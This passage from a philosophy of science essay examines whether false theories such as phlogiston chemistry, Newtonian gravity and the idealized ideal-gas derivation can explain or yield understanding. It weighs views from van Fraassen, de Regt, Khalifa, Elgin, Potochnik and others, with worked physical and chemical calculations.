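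| What people see | Phlogiston theory | Chemistry today |
|---|---|---|
| Wood burns | It gives off phlogiston | It combines with oxygen |
| A candle under a glass goes out | The air can hold no more phlogiston | Too little oxygen remains |
| A heated metal turns into a calx | It loses phlogiston | It gains oxygen |
| A calx heated with charcoal turns into metal | Phlogiston passes from charcoal to calx | Oxygen passes from calx to charcoal |

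Chemists still treat burning, rusting and smelting as processes of one kind. They have replaced phlogiston with oxygen, which moves in the opposite direction.

The theory also made a striking prediction. Joseph Priestley, an English chemist, thought that inflammable air, now called hydrogen, was phlogiston itself. If so, a calx should absorb it and become metal. In 1783 he used a large lens to focus sunlight on minium, a red calx of lead, in a vessel of inflammable air. The minium turned into lead and the air disappeared. According to Chang's *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, Priestley could not doubt that the calx was "actually imbibing something from the air".

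His French rival Antoine Lavoisier replied that the calx must have become lighter. In modern figures, 100 grams of minium react with 1.2 grams of hydrogen and leave 90.7 grams of lead and 10.5 grams of water. If the calx had only absorbed something, it could not have lost 9 grams. Priestley had missed the water because he had sealed his vessel with water, and he found it when he repeated the experiment over mercury.

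Weight was a general problem for the theory, because 100 grams of lead make about 110 grams of minium, although the lead is supposed to lose something. A few chemists suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. Most accepted that the metal also takes something in from the air, and in 1784 Henry Cavendish worked out a consistent version of this idea. He treated hydrogen as water with added phlogiston, and oxygen as water that lacks phlogiston. Write *M* for a metal, *W* for some water and *φ* for phlogiston, and ignore the exact amounts:

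- A metal becomes a calx: *M* + (*W* − *φ*) → (*M* − *φ* + *W*)
- Priestley's experiment: (*M* − *φ* + *W*) + (*W* + *φ*) → *M* + 2*W*
- Hydrogen burns in oxygen: (*W* + *φ*) + (*W* − *φ*) → 2*W*

In this version of the theory, the calx is heavier than the metal because it contains water, and Priestley's experiment should produce water, as it did. Cavendish thought it would be "very difficult to determine by experiment which of these opinions is the truest". Lavoisier's theory also had problems. He thought the heat of a fire comes out of oxygen gas, but gunpowder burns without air. He also thought all acids contain oxygen, but hydrochloric acid doesn't. Chang concludes that it is hard to say which theory fitted the known facts better at the time, and lists many respected chemists who held out against Lavoisier or sought a compromise after 1789.

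Cavendish's version is still false. Water is a compound, minium contains no water, and no single substance escapes from everything that burns.

### What Newton explained, and what he missed

Newton's law of gravity implies that a body of mass *M* gives anything at distance *d* an acceleration of *GM*/*d*², where *G* is a constant. The Moon therefore pulls the sea on the near side of the Earth slightly more than it pulls the Earth's centre, and the centre slightly more than the sea on the far side. The water bulges on both sides, and as the Earth turns, most coasts have two high tides a day. If *r* is the Earth's radius, the difference in pull between the near side and the centre is:

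*GM*/(*d* − *r*)² − *GM*/*d*² ≈ 2*GMr*/*d*³

The Sun pulls on the Earth nearly 180 times as strongly as the Moon does, but it is so far away that its pull hardly varies from one side of the Earth to the other. Because this variation decreases with the cube of distance, the Sun's effect on the tides is only about 46% of the Moon's. At new and full moon the two effects add up to 1.46 times the Moon's alone, and at half moon they partly cancel, leaving 0.54 times. This explains why tides are largest around new and full moon.

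The same law explains the planets' orbits. For a circular orbit of radius *r* and period *T* around the Sun, the acceleration that keeps the planet on its circle must equal the Sun's pull:

4π²*r*/*T*² = *GM*/*r*², so *T*² is proportional to *r*³

Mars is 1.52 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last 1.52 to the power of 1.5, or 1.88 Earth years, and it does.

Mercury was the exception. Its orbit is an ellipse that slowly rotates, mostly because the other planets pull on it. After astronomers subtracted the effect of those pulls, a rotation of 43 arcseconds per century remained, or one degree in more than 8,000 years. Some looked for an unseen planet nearer the Sun but never found one. In 1915 Einstein calculated the 43 arcseconds from general relativity. In his theory, the Sun curves space and time, and Mercury follows the straightest path available rather than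 being pulled by a force.

So Newton's theory is false in two ways. Its predictions are slightly off, and it includes a force that, according to general relativity, does not exist.

### "The theory explains" and "it happened because"

People still say that Newton's theory explains the tides. Van Fraassen lists several such cases in *The Scientific Image*, including Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom, which explained the colours of hydrogen although later observations contradicted it. He also cites Darwin, who wrote that a false theory could hardly explain so many facts as satisfactorily as natural selection does. Darwin would not have needed "as satisfactorily" if he had thought that false theories explain nothing.

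Such examples prove a stronger claim than the one van Fraassen was defending. Newton's theory is wrong about the motion of Mercury, which is observable, so the theory is not even empirically adequate. Van Fraassen holds that *having* an explanation requires an acceptable theory. A physicist today can therefore say that Newton's theory explains the tides, but to have an explanation of them herself, she must turn to general relativity or accept Newton's theory for limited purposes only.

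In other uses, however, "explains" is factive, like "knows". Suppose a man is coughing because he has breathed in dust, but his doctor suspects an infection. When the tests come back clear, she cannot tell him, "Your infection explains your cough, though you never had one." She has to say that an infection *would have* explained it.

The two uses differ in what does the explaining. For the doctor it is an infection, which cannot make anyone cough unless it exists, while for van Fraassen it is a theory, which exists whether or not it is true. Both uses can therefore be correct. Newton's theory explains the tides, but if there are no gravitational forces, it is false that the tides rise *because* the Moon exerts a force on the sea.

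Realists can accept this and add that "the theory explains the tides" only means that it would explain them if it were true. That seems too weak, because astrology would explain the date of Kennedy's death if it were true, yet hardly anyone says that astrology explains it. A chemist may say that Stahl *explained* burning by phlogiston, but she is unlikely to say that phlogiston theory *explains* why wood burns, whereas the present tense sounds natural for Newton and the tides. People seem to credit Newton's theory with something that phlogiston theory has less of and astrology lacks altogether. We can't tell from grammar what it is, so distinguishing the two kinds of sentence removes a contradiction but does not settle the dispute.

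### What people count as an explanation

Philosophers' own sense of what sounds right may be unusual. Braverman, Clevenger and colleagues, in *Intelligibility is Necessary for Scientific Explanation, but Accuracy May Not Be* (2012), therefore asked 297 American online workers. Each read three stories about a scientist who posts an account of how life, colour experiences or gamma-ray bursts arise. The stories varied in whether the account was right and whether anyone could understand it. Participants then rated how far they agreed that it "constitutes an explanation", from −3 to +3. After removing repeat participants and people who had misread a story, the researchers had 683 ratings. They compared people who had taken at least five college science courses with people who had taken fewer:

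| The account in the story | Five or more courses | Fewer than five |
|---|---|---|
| Shows how it actually happened | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| Shows how it may have happened | 0.97 | 1.31 |
| Shows how it may have happened, but proves false | 0.09 | −0.14 |
| Involves properties too exotic for anyone to grasp | −1.10 | −0.86 |

People with less science training rated the false accounts clearly lower than the correct ones. Among those with more training, the drop was smaller and not statistically significant. Braverman and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that scientists do not require explanations to be accurate.

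The evidence is very thin. The comparison in the trained group rests on 26 ratings of correct accounts and 22 of false ones. With so few ratings, the data are compatible with any true difference from about −0.4 to 1.8 points, which includes the 1.4-point drop in the other group. The trained group's average rating for false accounts was also close to zero, so they were undecided about whether a false account is an explanation at all. Their training was also only five college courses, which is not enough to make someone a scientist.

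Later experiments did include scientists. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, in *Explanation classification depends on understanding*, describe how Waskan, Harmon and colleagues (2014) told participants about a researcher's model of gamma-ray bursts. In one version, the model enabled the researcher to understand the bursts. In another, the model could make this possible, but nobody had yet used it to understand them. In a third, it was too complex for anyone ever to understand. In a check of whether readers had noticed the difference, 82% of those who read the third version picked "too complex". Both laypeople and scientists were more willing to say that the model provides an explanation when somebody had used it to understand something.

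That supports a link between explanation and understanding, but it doesn't show whether an explanation must be true. The first of these experiments also varied whether the model was accurate, but Waskan and colleagues left that comparison aside in their paper. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo add that readers may have taken the researcher's success as a sign that the model had some objective merit, such as capturing large-scale patterns.

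### Understanding as a skill

If explanations have to give understanding, a false theory can explain only if it can help someone understand. De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding: truth or dare?*, argues that it can. Scientists often understand things through theories and models that are unrealistic or even fictional, so we must either give up the idea that understanding requires truth or admit that scientists may understand very little. De Regt gives up the idea, which he can do because he regards understanding as a skill, the ability to use a theory to predict how something will behave, rather than a kind of knowledge.

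On this view a theory has to be intelligible to its users, but it need not be true. In 2005 de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. Newton's theory meets this test for anyone who can see, without working out numbers, that the Moon's uneven pull will raise water on both sides of the Earth. Phlogiston theory met it for Priestley, who could see that a calx heated in inflammable air should become metal. Intelligibility depends on the users. Newton's contemporaries Huygens and Leibniz found a force that acts across empty space absurd, but later physicists grew up with the idea and used it with ease.

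Intelligibility is not enough for understanding, since an astrologer also sees at a glance what his theory implies. In *How false theories can yield genuine understanding*, De Regt and Gijsbers (2017) also require theories to be effective, rather than true, meaning that they tend to produce correct predictions, practical applications and fruitful ideas for further research. Astrology fails this test. Newton's theory does very well, and phlogiston theory does well in part, because it led chemists to new experiments and let them predict which substances would turn a calx back into metal.

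But it is not obvious that Priestley understood why his minium turned into lead. He correctly predicted that it would, but he thought it was taking something in when it was giving up oxygen, so anyone who relied on his explanation would have expected it to get heavier. A defender of effectiveness can reasonably say that he understood some aspects of the reaction and not others. But effectiveness then comes close to being right about a limited range of observable facts, and a realist will want to know why a false theory is right about them.

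Rowbottom defends a bolder instrumentalism in *The Instrument of Science* (2019). He thinks science makes theoretical progress mainly by increasing our predictive power or our understanding of observable things. This "empirical understanding", as he calls it, does not require even approximately true ideas about unobservable things. Van Fraassen reads theories literally, but Rowbottom would take talk of unobservable things literally only so far as it involves observable properties or analogies with observable things. He also thinks claims about the unobservable are probably not even approximately true, whereas van Fraassen's agnostic suspends judgement about them.

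Phlogiston fits this view well. Chemists pictured it flowing from one body into another, like water, and the picture helped them connect burning with smelting. Oxygen fits less well, because chemists can collect it, weigh it and make water from it, so they already seem to know roughly what it is.

### Truths that people learn from false theories

The simplest realist answer is that understanding requires a correct explanation. Martín-Villuendas (2025), in *Scientific Understanding: No Veritism Without Realism, No Realism Without Veritism*, describes two versions of this view. For Michael Strevens, a person understands why something happened only if she grasps an explanation that is correct about the factors that made a difference to the outcome. Khalifa requires her to believe an explanation that is at least approximately true. He suggests that phlogiston theory gave chemists something less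 than understanding, such as knowledge of how to carry out certain experiments, or a "proto-understanding" that prepared the way for it.

In *Beyond Explanation*, Dellsén likewise distinguishes understanding a theory from understanding the world. Someone could master phlogiston theory and still have only a limited understanding of heat, as is often true of historians of chemistry.

"Proto-understanding" describes Priestley fairly well but seems to give Newton too little credit. Ross (2021), in *The Truth About Better Understanding?*, offers a more generous account that is still strictly factive. He holds that people do understand more by learning some false theories, but that their understanding consists entirely of true beliefs they pick up along the way. For example, a man from Espoo, next to Helsinki, tells a London bartender that he comes from Helsinki. The bartender now believes something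 false, but has also learnt that the man is Finnish and used to cold winters. If the man had said "Espoo", the bartender might have learnt nothing.

Ross supports this with two comparisons. In the first, two children both believe, falsely, that humans descend from apes. One thinks the change was gradual, and the other thinks it happened overnight. The first child understands evolution better because of the true belief that the change was gradual. In the second, two children share all the relevant true beliefs, and one also comes to believe that humans descend from apes but infers nothing from it. She does not seem to understand evolution any better than before.

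He treats astronomy the same way. The claim that the Sun goes round the Earth is not even approximately true, but astronomers who believed it could also learn that many heavenly bodies have regular orbits. He adds that they learnt that divine will does not move these bodies. That is historically doubtful, since Aristotle had divine movers keep the heavenly spheres turning, but his argument requires only that they gained some true beliefs.

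For phlogiston, the list of truths might include that burning and rusting are processes of one kind, and that whatever restores one calx is likely to restore others. Suppose two chemists in 1782 believe everything on that list, but only one also believes in phlogiston and identifies it with inflammable air. Her belief gives her a reason to heat minium in inflammable air that the other chemist lacks. Ross would say that this false belief gives her only a *capacity* to understand more, which she exercises when she arrives at a new truth. For de Regt, that capacity is understanding. The comparison cannot settle their disagreement, which is about whether understanding is an ability or a set of beliefs.

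Even if Ross is right, his view helps the realist less than it seems to. Most of the truths that chemists learnt from phlogiston theory concern observable things, such as what burns and what turns back into metal. An agnostic about everything unobservable could believe them all. So science could give people a great deal of understanding through theories that are wrong about the unobservable, even if understanding is strictly factive.

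### Right about what depends on what

In *Explanation, Truth and Structural Realism*, Woodward argues that we explain something by showing what it depends on, and so what would have happened if things had been different. On his account, an explanation must be at least approximately right about those dependencies, within the range of cases to which it applies, and about the quantities in them, but it can be wrong about what the things involved really are. J. J. Thomson, who discovered the electron, had mistaken ideas about how electrons are arranged inside atoms, but he was right about how electric and magnetic fields deflect them.

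On this view Newton's theory does explain the tides. If the Moon were twice as far away, the formula above implies that its effect on the sea would be an eighth as large, and general relativity gives practically the same answer. Newton's theory doesn't explain the last 43 arcseconds of Mercury's motion, because it gets the dependence wrong there. Woodward adds that, as far as we can tell, virtually all known theories hold only within some range, as Newton's does. Science would therefore contain hardly any explanations if false theories explained nothing.

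Phlogiston theory was right that whether a calx turns back into metal depends on what it is heated with, but wrong about how the calx's weight changes. Ladyman (2011), in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*, similarly argues that the theory described the causal or lawlike structure of the world correctly to some extent. The idea that a theory can be partly right seems to best account for why we say that Newton's theory "explains" and Stahl's "explained", but say neither of astrology.

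Woodward links his view to structural realism, which holds that science correctly describes how things are related, though not what they are, and often keeps these descriptions when theories change. He reports an objection from Stathis Psillos, a leading defender of realism, who sees no principled way to separate how things are related from what they are. The objection also has some force against Rowbottom. A chemist who learns that the substance leaving the calx has weight, feeds a flame and forms water with hydrogen has learnt both how it behaves and a good part of what it is. Woodward replies that the separation comes naturally in many cases. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light was a wave in an invisible material, the ether. There is no ether, but many of their equations for reflection and refraction were right.

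Newton's theory shows that the separation takes some care. Woodward's own example of a dependency is that the force of gravity between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them. If general relativity is right and there is no such force, then it can't depend on anything. The way bodies move still depends on their masses and distances. But we can observe how planets and tides move, so the more carefully we state what Newton got right, the closer it comes to something an empiricist could believe.

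Woodward's account of explanation is only partly compatible with constructive empiricism. Its dependencies include claims about what *would* happen if the Moon were further away, and Woodward points out that a constructive empiricist would reject them as claims about the world. Van Fraassen could believe only that every actual tide fits Newton's formula to within some small error.

But Woodward agrees with van Fraassen that scientists should not believe a theory just because it would explain well, and that they need separate evidence that excludes its rivals. If a phenomenon has an explanation, if any explanation must be approximately right about the dependencies, and if the evidence excludes every candidate but one, then the remaining candidate is approximately right. The argument depends on the second premise, since without it the remaining candidate might explain the phenomenon and still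 be false. It also depends on the list of candidates being complete. In 1784 the evidence had not yet excluded either Cavendish's theory or Lavoisier's, and neither was entirely right.

### Does a truth-centred account need realism?

Khalifa's account of understanding is meant to suit both realists and anti-realists. An explanation must be approximately true about what made a difference, but each reader may decide, within reason, in what sense the difference-makers must exist. A realist can insist that electrons exist, while an anti-realist can require only empirical adequacy. Khalifa also allows people to accept an explanation for a purpose without believing it.

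Martín-Villuendas argues that this neutrality is unstable. Khalifa measures everyone's understanding against an ideal that no one could improve on, so he needs a notion of truth that provides that standard. Treating "true" as a mere device for agreeing with statements doesn't provide one. If truth were only agreement among our beliefs, each community could have its own truth, and a community of phlogiston chemists might understand burning as well as anyone. Khalifa therefore seems to need truth to depend on how the world is, whatever anyone thinks. Martín-Villuendas adds that if effective falsehoods can count towards scientific knowledge, as Khalifa's talk of acceptance suggests, it is no longer clear what is special about truth.

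The second point is a difficulty for Khalifa because it brings him close to de Regt and Gijsbers. The first is also persuasive, but it leads only to a realism that van Fraassen already accepts, the view that a world independent of our minds makes our statements true or false. He reads theories literally, so for him phlogiston theory was false because there is no phlogiston, however useful it was to chemists.

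## The ideal gas: understanding through assumptions known to be false

Stahl believed that phlogiston existed, but physicists who study gases knowingly use a false assumption, that the molecules of a gas do not affect one another. Philosophers call such an assumption an idealization. Idealizations are harder than phlogiston to reconcile with the premise that only what is true explains anything, because a realist cannot treat them as mistakes that science later corrected.

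The ideal gas law relates the pressure *P*, volume *V* and absolute temperature *T* of a gas:

*PV* = *NkT*

Here *N* is the number of molecules in the container, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Chemists usually write the right-hand side as *nRT*, where *n* is the number of moles. Robert Boyle and later experimenters arrived at the law by measuring gases. Physicists now also derive it from statistical mechanics, which works out how matter behaves in bulk from the statistics of its particles.

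### Where the false assumption enters

Doyle, Egan and colleagues, in *Non-Factive Understanding*, set out the derivation more fully than earlier philosophers had. It has four steps:

1. Add up all the states the gas could be in, giving less weight to states with a high energy *E*. The total is called the partition function: *Z* = Σ e^(−*E*/*kT*).
2. Assume that the molecules do not interact. The energy of the gas is then just the energy of one molecule plus the energy of the next, and so on. Because e^(−(*E*₁ + *E*₂)/*kT*) = e^(−*E*₁/*kT*) × e^(−*E*₂/*kT*), the sum splits into a product of *N* identical sums, one for each molecule.
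3. A molecule on its own could be anywhere in the container, so doubling the volume doubles the number of states open to it. Each of the *N* sums therefore equals *V* × *f*(*T*), where *f* depends only on temperature. Swapping two identical molecules does not produce a new state, so divide by *N*! to avoid counting the same state many times: *Z* = *Vᴺ f*(*T*)*ᴺ*/*N*!
4. The pressure is *kT* times the rate at which ln *Z* grows with volume. Since ln *Z* is *N* ln *V* plus terms that do not involve *V*, that rate is *N*/*V*. So *P* = *NkT*/*V*, which is the ideal gas law.

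The false assumption enters at step 2, and step 3 relies on it too. If molecules attract one another and take up room, the energy of each depends on where all the others are. The sum no longer splits, and the whole container is no longer available to each molecule.

Doyle and colleagues add that the assumption contradicts the rest of the derivation, because molecules have to interact a little for the gas to settle at one temperature. That goes too far, because molecules that never interacted with each other could still settle at the temperature of the walls by exchanging energy with them.

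The van der Waals equation shows how much the assumption matters. It corrects the ideal gas law with two constants for each gas, *a* for the attraction between molecules and *b* for the room they take up:

(*P* + *an*²/*V*²)(*V* − *nb*) = *nRT*

For carbon dioxide, *a* is about 3.59 and *b* about 0.0427, in units of litres, atmospheres and moles. At 298 K, or 25°C, *RT* is 24.45. One mole in a half-litre bottle therefore has a pressure of:

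*P* = 24.45 ÷ (0.5 − 0.0427) − 3.59 ÷ 0.5² = 53.5 − 14.4 = 39.1 atmospheres

| Volume of one mole | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation | Ideal gas law is too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.5 litres | 0.998 atm | 0.994 atm | 0.4% |
| 0.5 litres | 48.9 atm | 39.1 atm | 25% |

In 24.5 litres the molecules are on average about ten times their own width apart and their attraction hardly matters, but in half a litre they are only about three times their width apart.

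### Falsehoods that science keeps

Catherine Elgin, a philosopher at Harvard, calls useful idealizations "felicitous falsehoods" and thinks they are a permanent part of scientific understanding. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022), she compares the models that contain them to telescopes, which show things nobody could see without them, rather than to spectacles, which make up for a defect in someone's eyes.

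Her main argument is that too much accuracy hides patterns. Biologists often treat a population as infinite, which removes the effects of chance on which genes get passed on. No population is infinite, and chance always plays some part, but a complete record of every birth and death would make it harder to see the effects of everything else. Similarly, hydrogen and carbon dioxide have different values of *a* and *b*, but the simple law leaves these out and shows what the two gases have in common.

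However, Elgin's discussion of gases confused the ideal gas law with the model from which physicists derive it. In 2007 she described the law as an account of a gas whose molecules have no size and do not attract one another. As Doyle and colleagues point out, those assumptions belong to the model. The law relates only pressure, volume, temperature and the amount of gas, so a nineteenth-century chemist who doubted that there were molecules could have used it in the form *PV* = *nRT*.

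Her critics shared the confusion. Mizrahi (2012), in *Idealizations and scientific understanding*, takes the quasi-factivist view that more accuracy would always improve understanding, and defends the law as a partial truth about gases. He may be right, but that leaves open whether a false claim about molecules helps people understand why the law holds.

The case matters for constructive empiricism because the ideal gas law relates things that people can measure, while the false assumption in its derivation concerns things nobody can see. If the derivation gives understanding, a false claim about the unobservable can help explain a regularity among observable things.

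### Three conditions

Doyle and colleagues say that non-factivism is correct if at least one claim meets three conditions:

- Falsehood: the claim is false.
- Provision: accepting it gives understanding of something.
- Parity: dropping it, or accepting a more accurate claim instead, would not give better understanding.

The parity condition rules out falsehoods that are only steps toward a better understanding. Copernicus understood the planets to some extent although he gave them circular orbits, but Kepler's ellipses gave a better understanding, so the circular orbits fail the condition. To meet it, a falsehood must give at least as good an understanding as the more accurate claim. Khalifa, who wrote the paper with three others, argues elsewhere that understanding requires approximate truth.

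The assumption that molecules do not interact is false, but some philosophers reply that it is close enough to the truth. John Greco points out that we willingly say someone knows it is three o'clock when it is really 3:01. Perhaps people understand the gas law because they know something true, namely that the assumption is approximately true.

Doyle and colleagues answer that nothing in a gas corresponds to the missing minute, since more than a few of the molecules interact. This seems to overlook how weak the interactions are. By the van der Waals equation, attraction lowers the energy of the carbon dioxide in 24.5 litres by about 15 joules, while the molecules' movement through the container accounts for about 3,700 joules. In that sense, the assumption that molecules don't interact is very nearly true of a thin gas. Their better answer is that an approximately true claim is still false,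 and that Greco has not shown that putting the exact truth into the derivation would improve anyone's understanding.

### What the assumption provides

Doyle and colleagues list four benefits of the assumption as evidence for the provision condition. The assumption makes the calculation manageable, because without it the factor *Vᴺ* becomes a sum over the positions of all the molecules at once. It shows that the forces between molecules are irrelevant to the law, because the law follows even when those forces are zero. It forms part of an explanation. And it helps physicists build models of other things.

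The claim about explanation is the most disputed, because "explain" is often factive. Doyle and colleagues suggest that scientists use the word differently from other people, but the survey they cite, by Braverman and colleagues, is very thin evidence for that. The derivation itself supports the claim better, because it shows how the pressure would change if the temperature or volume changed, which is what Woodward requires of an explanation. A realist can reply that the explanation comes from the true parts of the derivation, such as the fact that a larger container gives each molecule more places to be. But the law does not follow from those parts without an assumption about the forces.

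Liquid helium is their most striking example of a new model. Physicists can treat it as a gas of atoms that do not interact but do obey quantum mechanics. Below a certain temperature, a large share of the atoms in such a gas settle into the single state of lowest energy, which is called Bose condensation. The temperature depends on the mass *m* of an atom and the number of atoms *ρ* in a unit of volume:

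*T* = (2π*ħ*²/*mk*) × (*ρ*/2.612)^(2/3)

Here *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Liquid helium has a density of about 145 kilograms, or 2.18 × 10²⁸ atoms, per cubic metre, which gives a temperature of 3.1 K. Doyle and colleagues give 3.3 K. Real helium becomes a superfluid, a liquid that flows without friction, at 2.17 K, so both figures are more than 40% too high. Doyle and colleagues argue that the model still predicts that there will be a transition, even though it is not even approximately true.

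The example shows that an idealization can be fruitful well outside the range where it is nearly true. It is weaker evidence for parity, because the simple model gives some understanding of helium but a more accurate one gives more. On the standard account, which goes back to the physicist Lev Landau, helium flows without friction because of the forces between its atoms, and a condensate of atoms that did not interact would not be a superfluid. Computer simulations that include the forces also predict the transition temperature almost exactly.

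### Does a more accurate equation give better understanding?

Dropping the assumption without replacing it would not improve anyone's understanding of the gas law, because the derivation would stop at step 1. The parity condition therefore depends on whether something more accurate could replace the assumption.

Mizrahi argues that the van der Waals equation covers a wider range of temperatures and pressures than the ideal gas law and explains why gases depart from that law. Doyle and colleagues reply that someone who derives the van der Waals equation understands a different equation, and need not understand the ideal gas law any better.

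They also appeal to what scientists do. If more accuracy always improved understanding, every other equation for gases would be a step towards the virial expansion, which physicists can make as accurate as they like:

*PV*/*NkT* = 1 + *B*/*V* + *C*/*V*² + …

*B* corrects for interactions between pairs of molecules, *C* for interactions among three, and so on. Scientists who have this expansion still develop other equations, such as the Redlich–Kwong equation, whose constants come from measurements of each gas.

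The reply about changing the subject is correct if we want to understand the law. But an engineer who asks why a half-litre bottle of carbon dioxide is at 39 atmospheres and not 49 wants to understand the gas, and the van der Waals equation plainly helps her more than the ideal gas law does. The evidence from practice is also ambiguous, because an equation with fitted constants may be popular for its convenience even if it gives little understanding.

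The virial expansion raises a more serious problem, because it leads back to the ideal gas law without assuming that the molecules do not interact. When the gas is thin enough, all the terms after the 1 are tiny, leaving *PV* = *NkT*. For a mole of carbon dioxide at 298 K, the van der Waals equation implies that *B* is about −0.10 litres. The *B*/*V* term then lowers the pressure by 0.4% in 24.5 litres and by 21% in half a litre. The calculation shows why ignoring the interactions works for a thin gas but fails for a dense one.

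Doyle and colleagues answer that this derivation needs its own idealization, in which the volume and the number of molecules both grow to infinity while the density stays the same. This appears to be a mistake, because the correction terms depend on the density and so would not shrink. They shrink as the gas gets thinner and vanish only at zero density, when there is no gas left. A quasi-factivist does not need them to vanish, because no real gas obeys the law exactly. She can truly say that the law is right to within half a per cent in 24.5 litres. Physicists do use infinite systems elsewhere in statistical mechanics, but philosophers disagree about whether that counts as an idealization, and Norton thinks it does not.

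Their other answer is to compare the two derivations on the four benefits:

| | Assuming no interactions | Virial expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of calculation | Better | Worse |
| Irrelevance of the forces | Shows more clearly *that* they are irrelevant | Shows more clearly *why* |
| Explains the law | Yes | Yes |
| Helps to build new models | Yes | Yes, though physicists have usually begun with idealizations |

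They call the result mixed, if not slightly in favour of non-factivism, and say that some people will care most about the benefits that the simple derivation provides better. This is reasonable for a student who wants to see what all thin gases have in common, but the virial expansion is better for one who wants to know why the law holds and when it will fail, because the simple derivation doesn't show that the law ever fails. Many physicists learn both, and seem to understand the law better for it. This makes the parity condition easier to meet than it looks, though it doesn't refute the condition, which is about accepting the more accurate claim *instead* of the false one.

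### Marking what makes no difference

Strevens explains the role of the false assumption differently. In a passage quoted by Doyle and colleagues, he writes that a model that sets the long-range forces between molecules to zero is, properly interpreted, a true claim that these forces make no difference to whether the law approximately holds. He calls the details that such models distort "explanatory irrelevancies" (quoted in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*).

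This fits the gas in 24.5 litres very well. It also lets a realist keep most of premise 2, since the message of the model is true even though one of its sentences is false. Doyle and colleagues nevertheless think Strevens supports their view. On their reading, he allows people to *accept*, for the purpose of the derivation, that the molecules do not interact, while *believing* only that the interactions make no difference.

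Angela Potochnik objects that scientists also idealize factors that do make a difference. In *Idealization and Many Aims*, she points out that a biologist studying what natural selection contributed to a trait may assume an infinite population even if chance affected the outcome, as long as chance did not overwhelm selection. Likewise, someone can use the ideal gas law to explain a gas's pressure even if the forces between its molecules have changed that pressure somewhat, as long as they have not changed it too much.

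For Potochnik, understanding a phenomenon means grasping a causal pattern that it fits and that addresses what the person wants to know. The same phenomenon fits many patterns. When a can of hairspray gets hot in a parked car, its pressure rises as the gas law predicts, and the car heats up because sunlight enters through the windows more easily than infrared radiation from the seats escapes. Each pattern requires different simplifications. She concludes that understanding, not truth, is the ultimate epistemic aim of science, and that understanding takes priority when the two conflict. On her view, a person can understand that the pressure in a balloon doubled because its volume halved and *PV* = *nRT*, but cannot *know* that *PV* = *nRT* in the balloon, because the equation is not strictly true.

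In *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik supports this by pointing out that scientists keep using the ideal gas law when more accurate equations are available. A critic could say that they only want to save work, as people do when they use 3.14 for π without understanding circles any better. She would answer that the gas law shows a pattern across many gases, whereas 3.14 shows nothing that π does not. That is a good answer, but the true statement "all thin gases come close to obeying *PV* = *NkT*" describes the same pattern. Potochnik agrees that idealized models can be true of patterns, and that science gives us knowledge of them. She denies only that this makes the models true of the gases they explain. She also says that her view doesn't require giving up scientific realism, so a philosopher can reject the premise that only truths explain without moving closer to van Fraassen.

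### Can true statements do the same work?

Elgin uses idealizations to argue against veritism, the view that truth is the basic good in matters of knowledge. Veritists hold that some state that requires truth, such as true belief, is valuable for its own sake, and that everything else that helps us know the world is valuable because of its relation to that state. Elgin thinks veritism cannot adequately account for science, which is full of falsehoods that scientists have no wish to remove.

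Nawar (2019), in *Veritism refuted?*, replies that for every useful falsehood there is a truth that can serve the same purpose. For example, a student can accept that molecules have a size but that it does not matter at low pressure, rather than accept that they have no size. Nawar adds that someone who recognises an idealization as such understands more than someone who takes it for the literal truth, and that recognising it involves grasping something true.

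In *Replies*, Elgin (2020) answers that such statements may deserve belief but cannot replace the falsehoods as premises. She is right about this derivation, because the partition function splits into *N* separate sums if there are no forces, but not if the forces merely do not matter at low pressure. But the virial expansion reaches nearly the same result from premises that include the forces, so someone willing to do the extra mathematics can replace the falsehood here.

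Elgin also thinks that extra accuracy can mislead. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that people expect a speaker to give no more information than the occasion requires. If a teacher writes out the whole virial expansion for a thin gas, her students will assume that every term matters. Nawar replies that the teacher can tell them otherwise, and that what a speaker suggests has no bearing on what a person grasps. Elgin answers that Grice's rule is good for conversation because it is good for thinking. People see how the important factors are related when the unimportant ones are left out. She is probably right about how people learn, but it does not follow that someone who has already mastered the full equation understands less.

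Another of Elgin's arguments comes from Paul Teller. Sound has no single speed in a room, because the air is slightly warmer in some places than in others, so anyone who gives an exact speed has idealized. Teller concludes that science consists of idealizations. A veritist can easily answer by giving a range, since it is true that sound travels at between 340 and 346 metres per second everywhere in a room at about 20°C.

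Nawar has a second defence of veritism in case some falsehoods are irreplaceable. He says that veritists condemn *believing* falsehoods, while Elgin herself recommends only that scientists *accept* them, in Cohen's sense of treating them as premises. Doyle and colleagues agree that falsehoods can be a means to understanding whose value comes from the truths they help us see. Elgin replies that general relativity is valuable for more than the true beliefs and further research it leads to, because it is itself a deep understanding of the physical world. A veritist could say that this value lies in how much truth the theory contains. In Nawar's example, someone who thinks that the Shard, a 310-metre London skyscraper, is 305 metres high is wrong, but her belief implies many truths, such as that it is over 300 metres high. Nawar admits that nobody has found a satisfactory way to measure how close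 a theory is to the truth.

Nawar and Elgin would give physicists much the same advice about using the ideal gas. If Nawar's fallback position is right, a realist can give up the premise that only truths explain and still hold that science aims at truth and that idealizations are one means of reaching it.

### The physicist and the agnostic

Physicists explain a gas law by assuming that molecules, which are unobservable, do not attract one another, and they believe this assumption is false. This counts against Park's view that only people who believe a theory can explain anything with it, at least if believing a theory means believing every premise. But the example supports constructive empiricism less than it first seems to, because a physicist is not agnostic about molecules. She believes that gases consist of them, and she rejects the assumption because she believes that they attract one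 another.

The agnostic suspends judgement about molecules. She can reject the model as a whole, because the pressure in the half-litre bottle conflicts with it, without believing in molecules that interact. The physicist says that the assumption of no interaction works for a thin gas because the molecules are far apart, and she believes this. The agnostic can give the same explanation, speaking within the theory without believing it. Dellsén and Khalifa disagreed, in the case of the chemists, about whether someone like her understands as well as a believer does. The idealization does not help to answer that question, because the physicist who uses the false assumption still believes in molecules, and so her understanding does not show that the belief is unnecessary.

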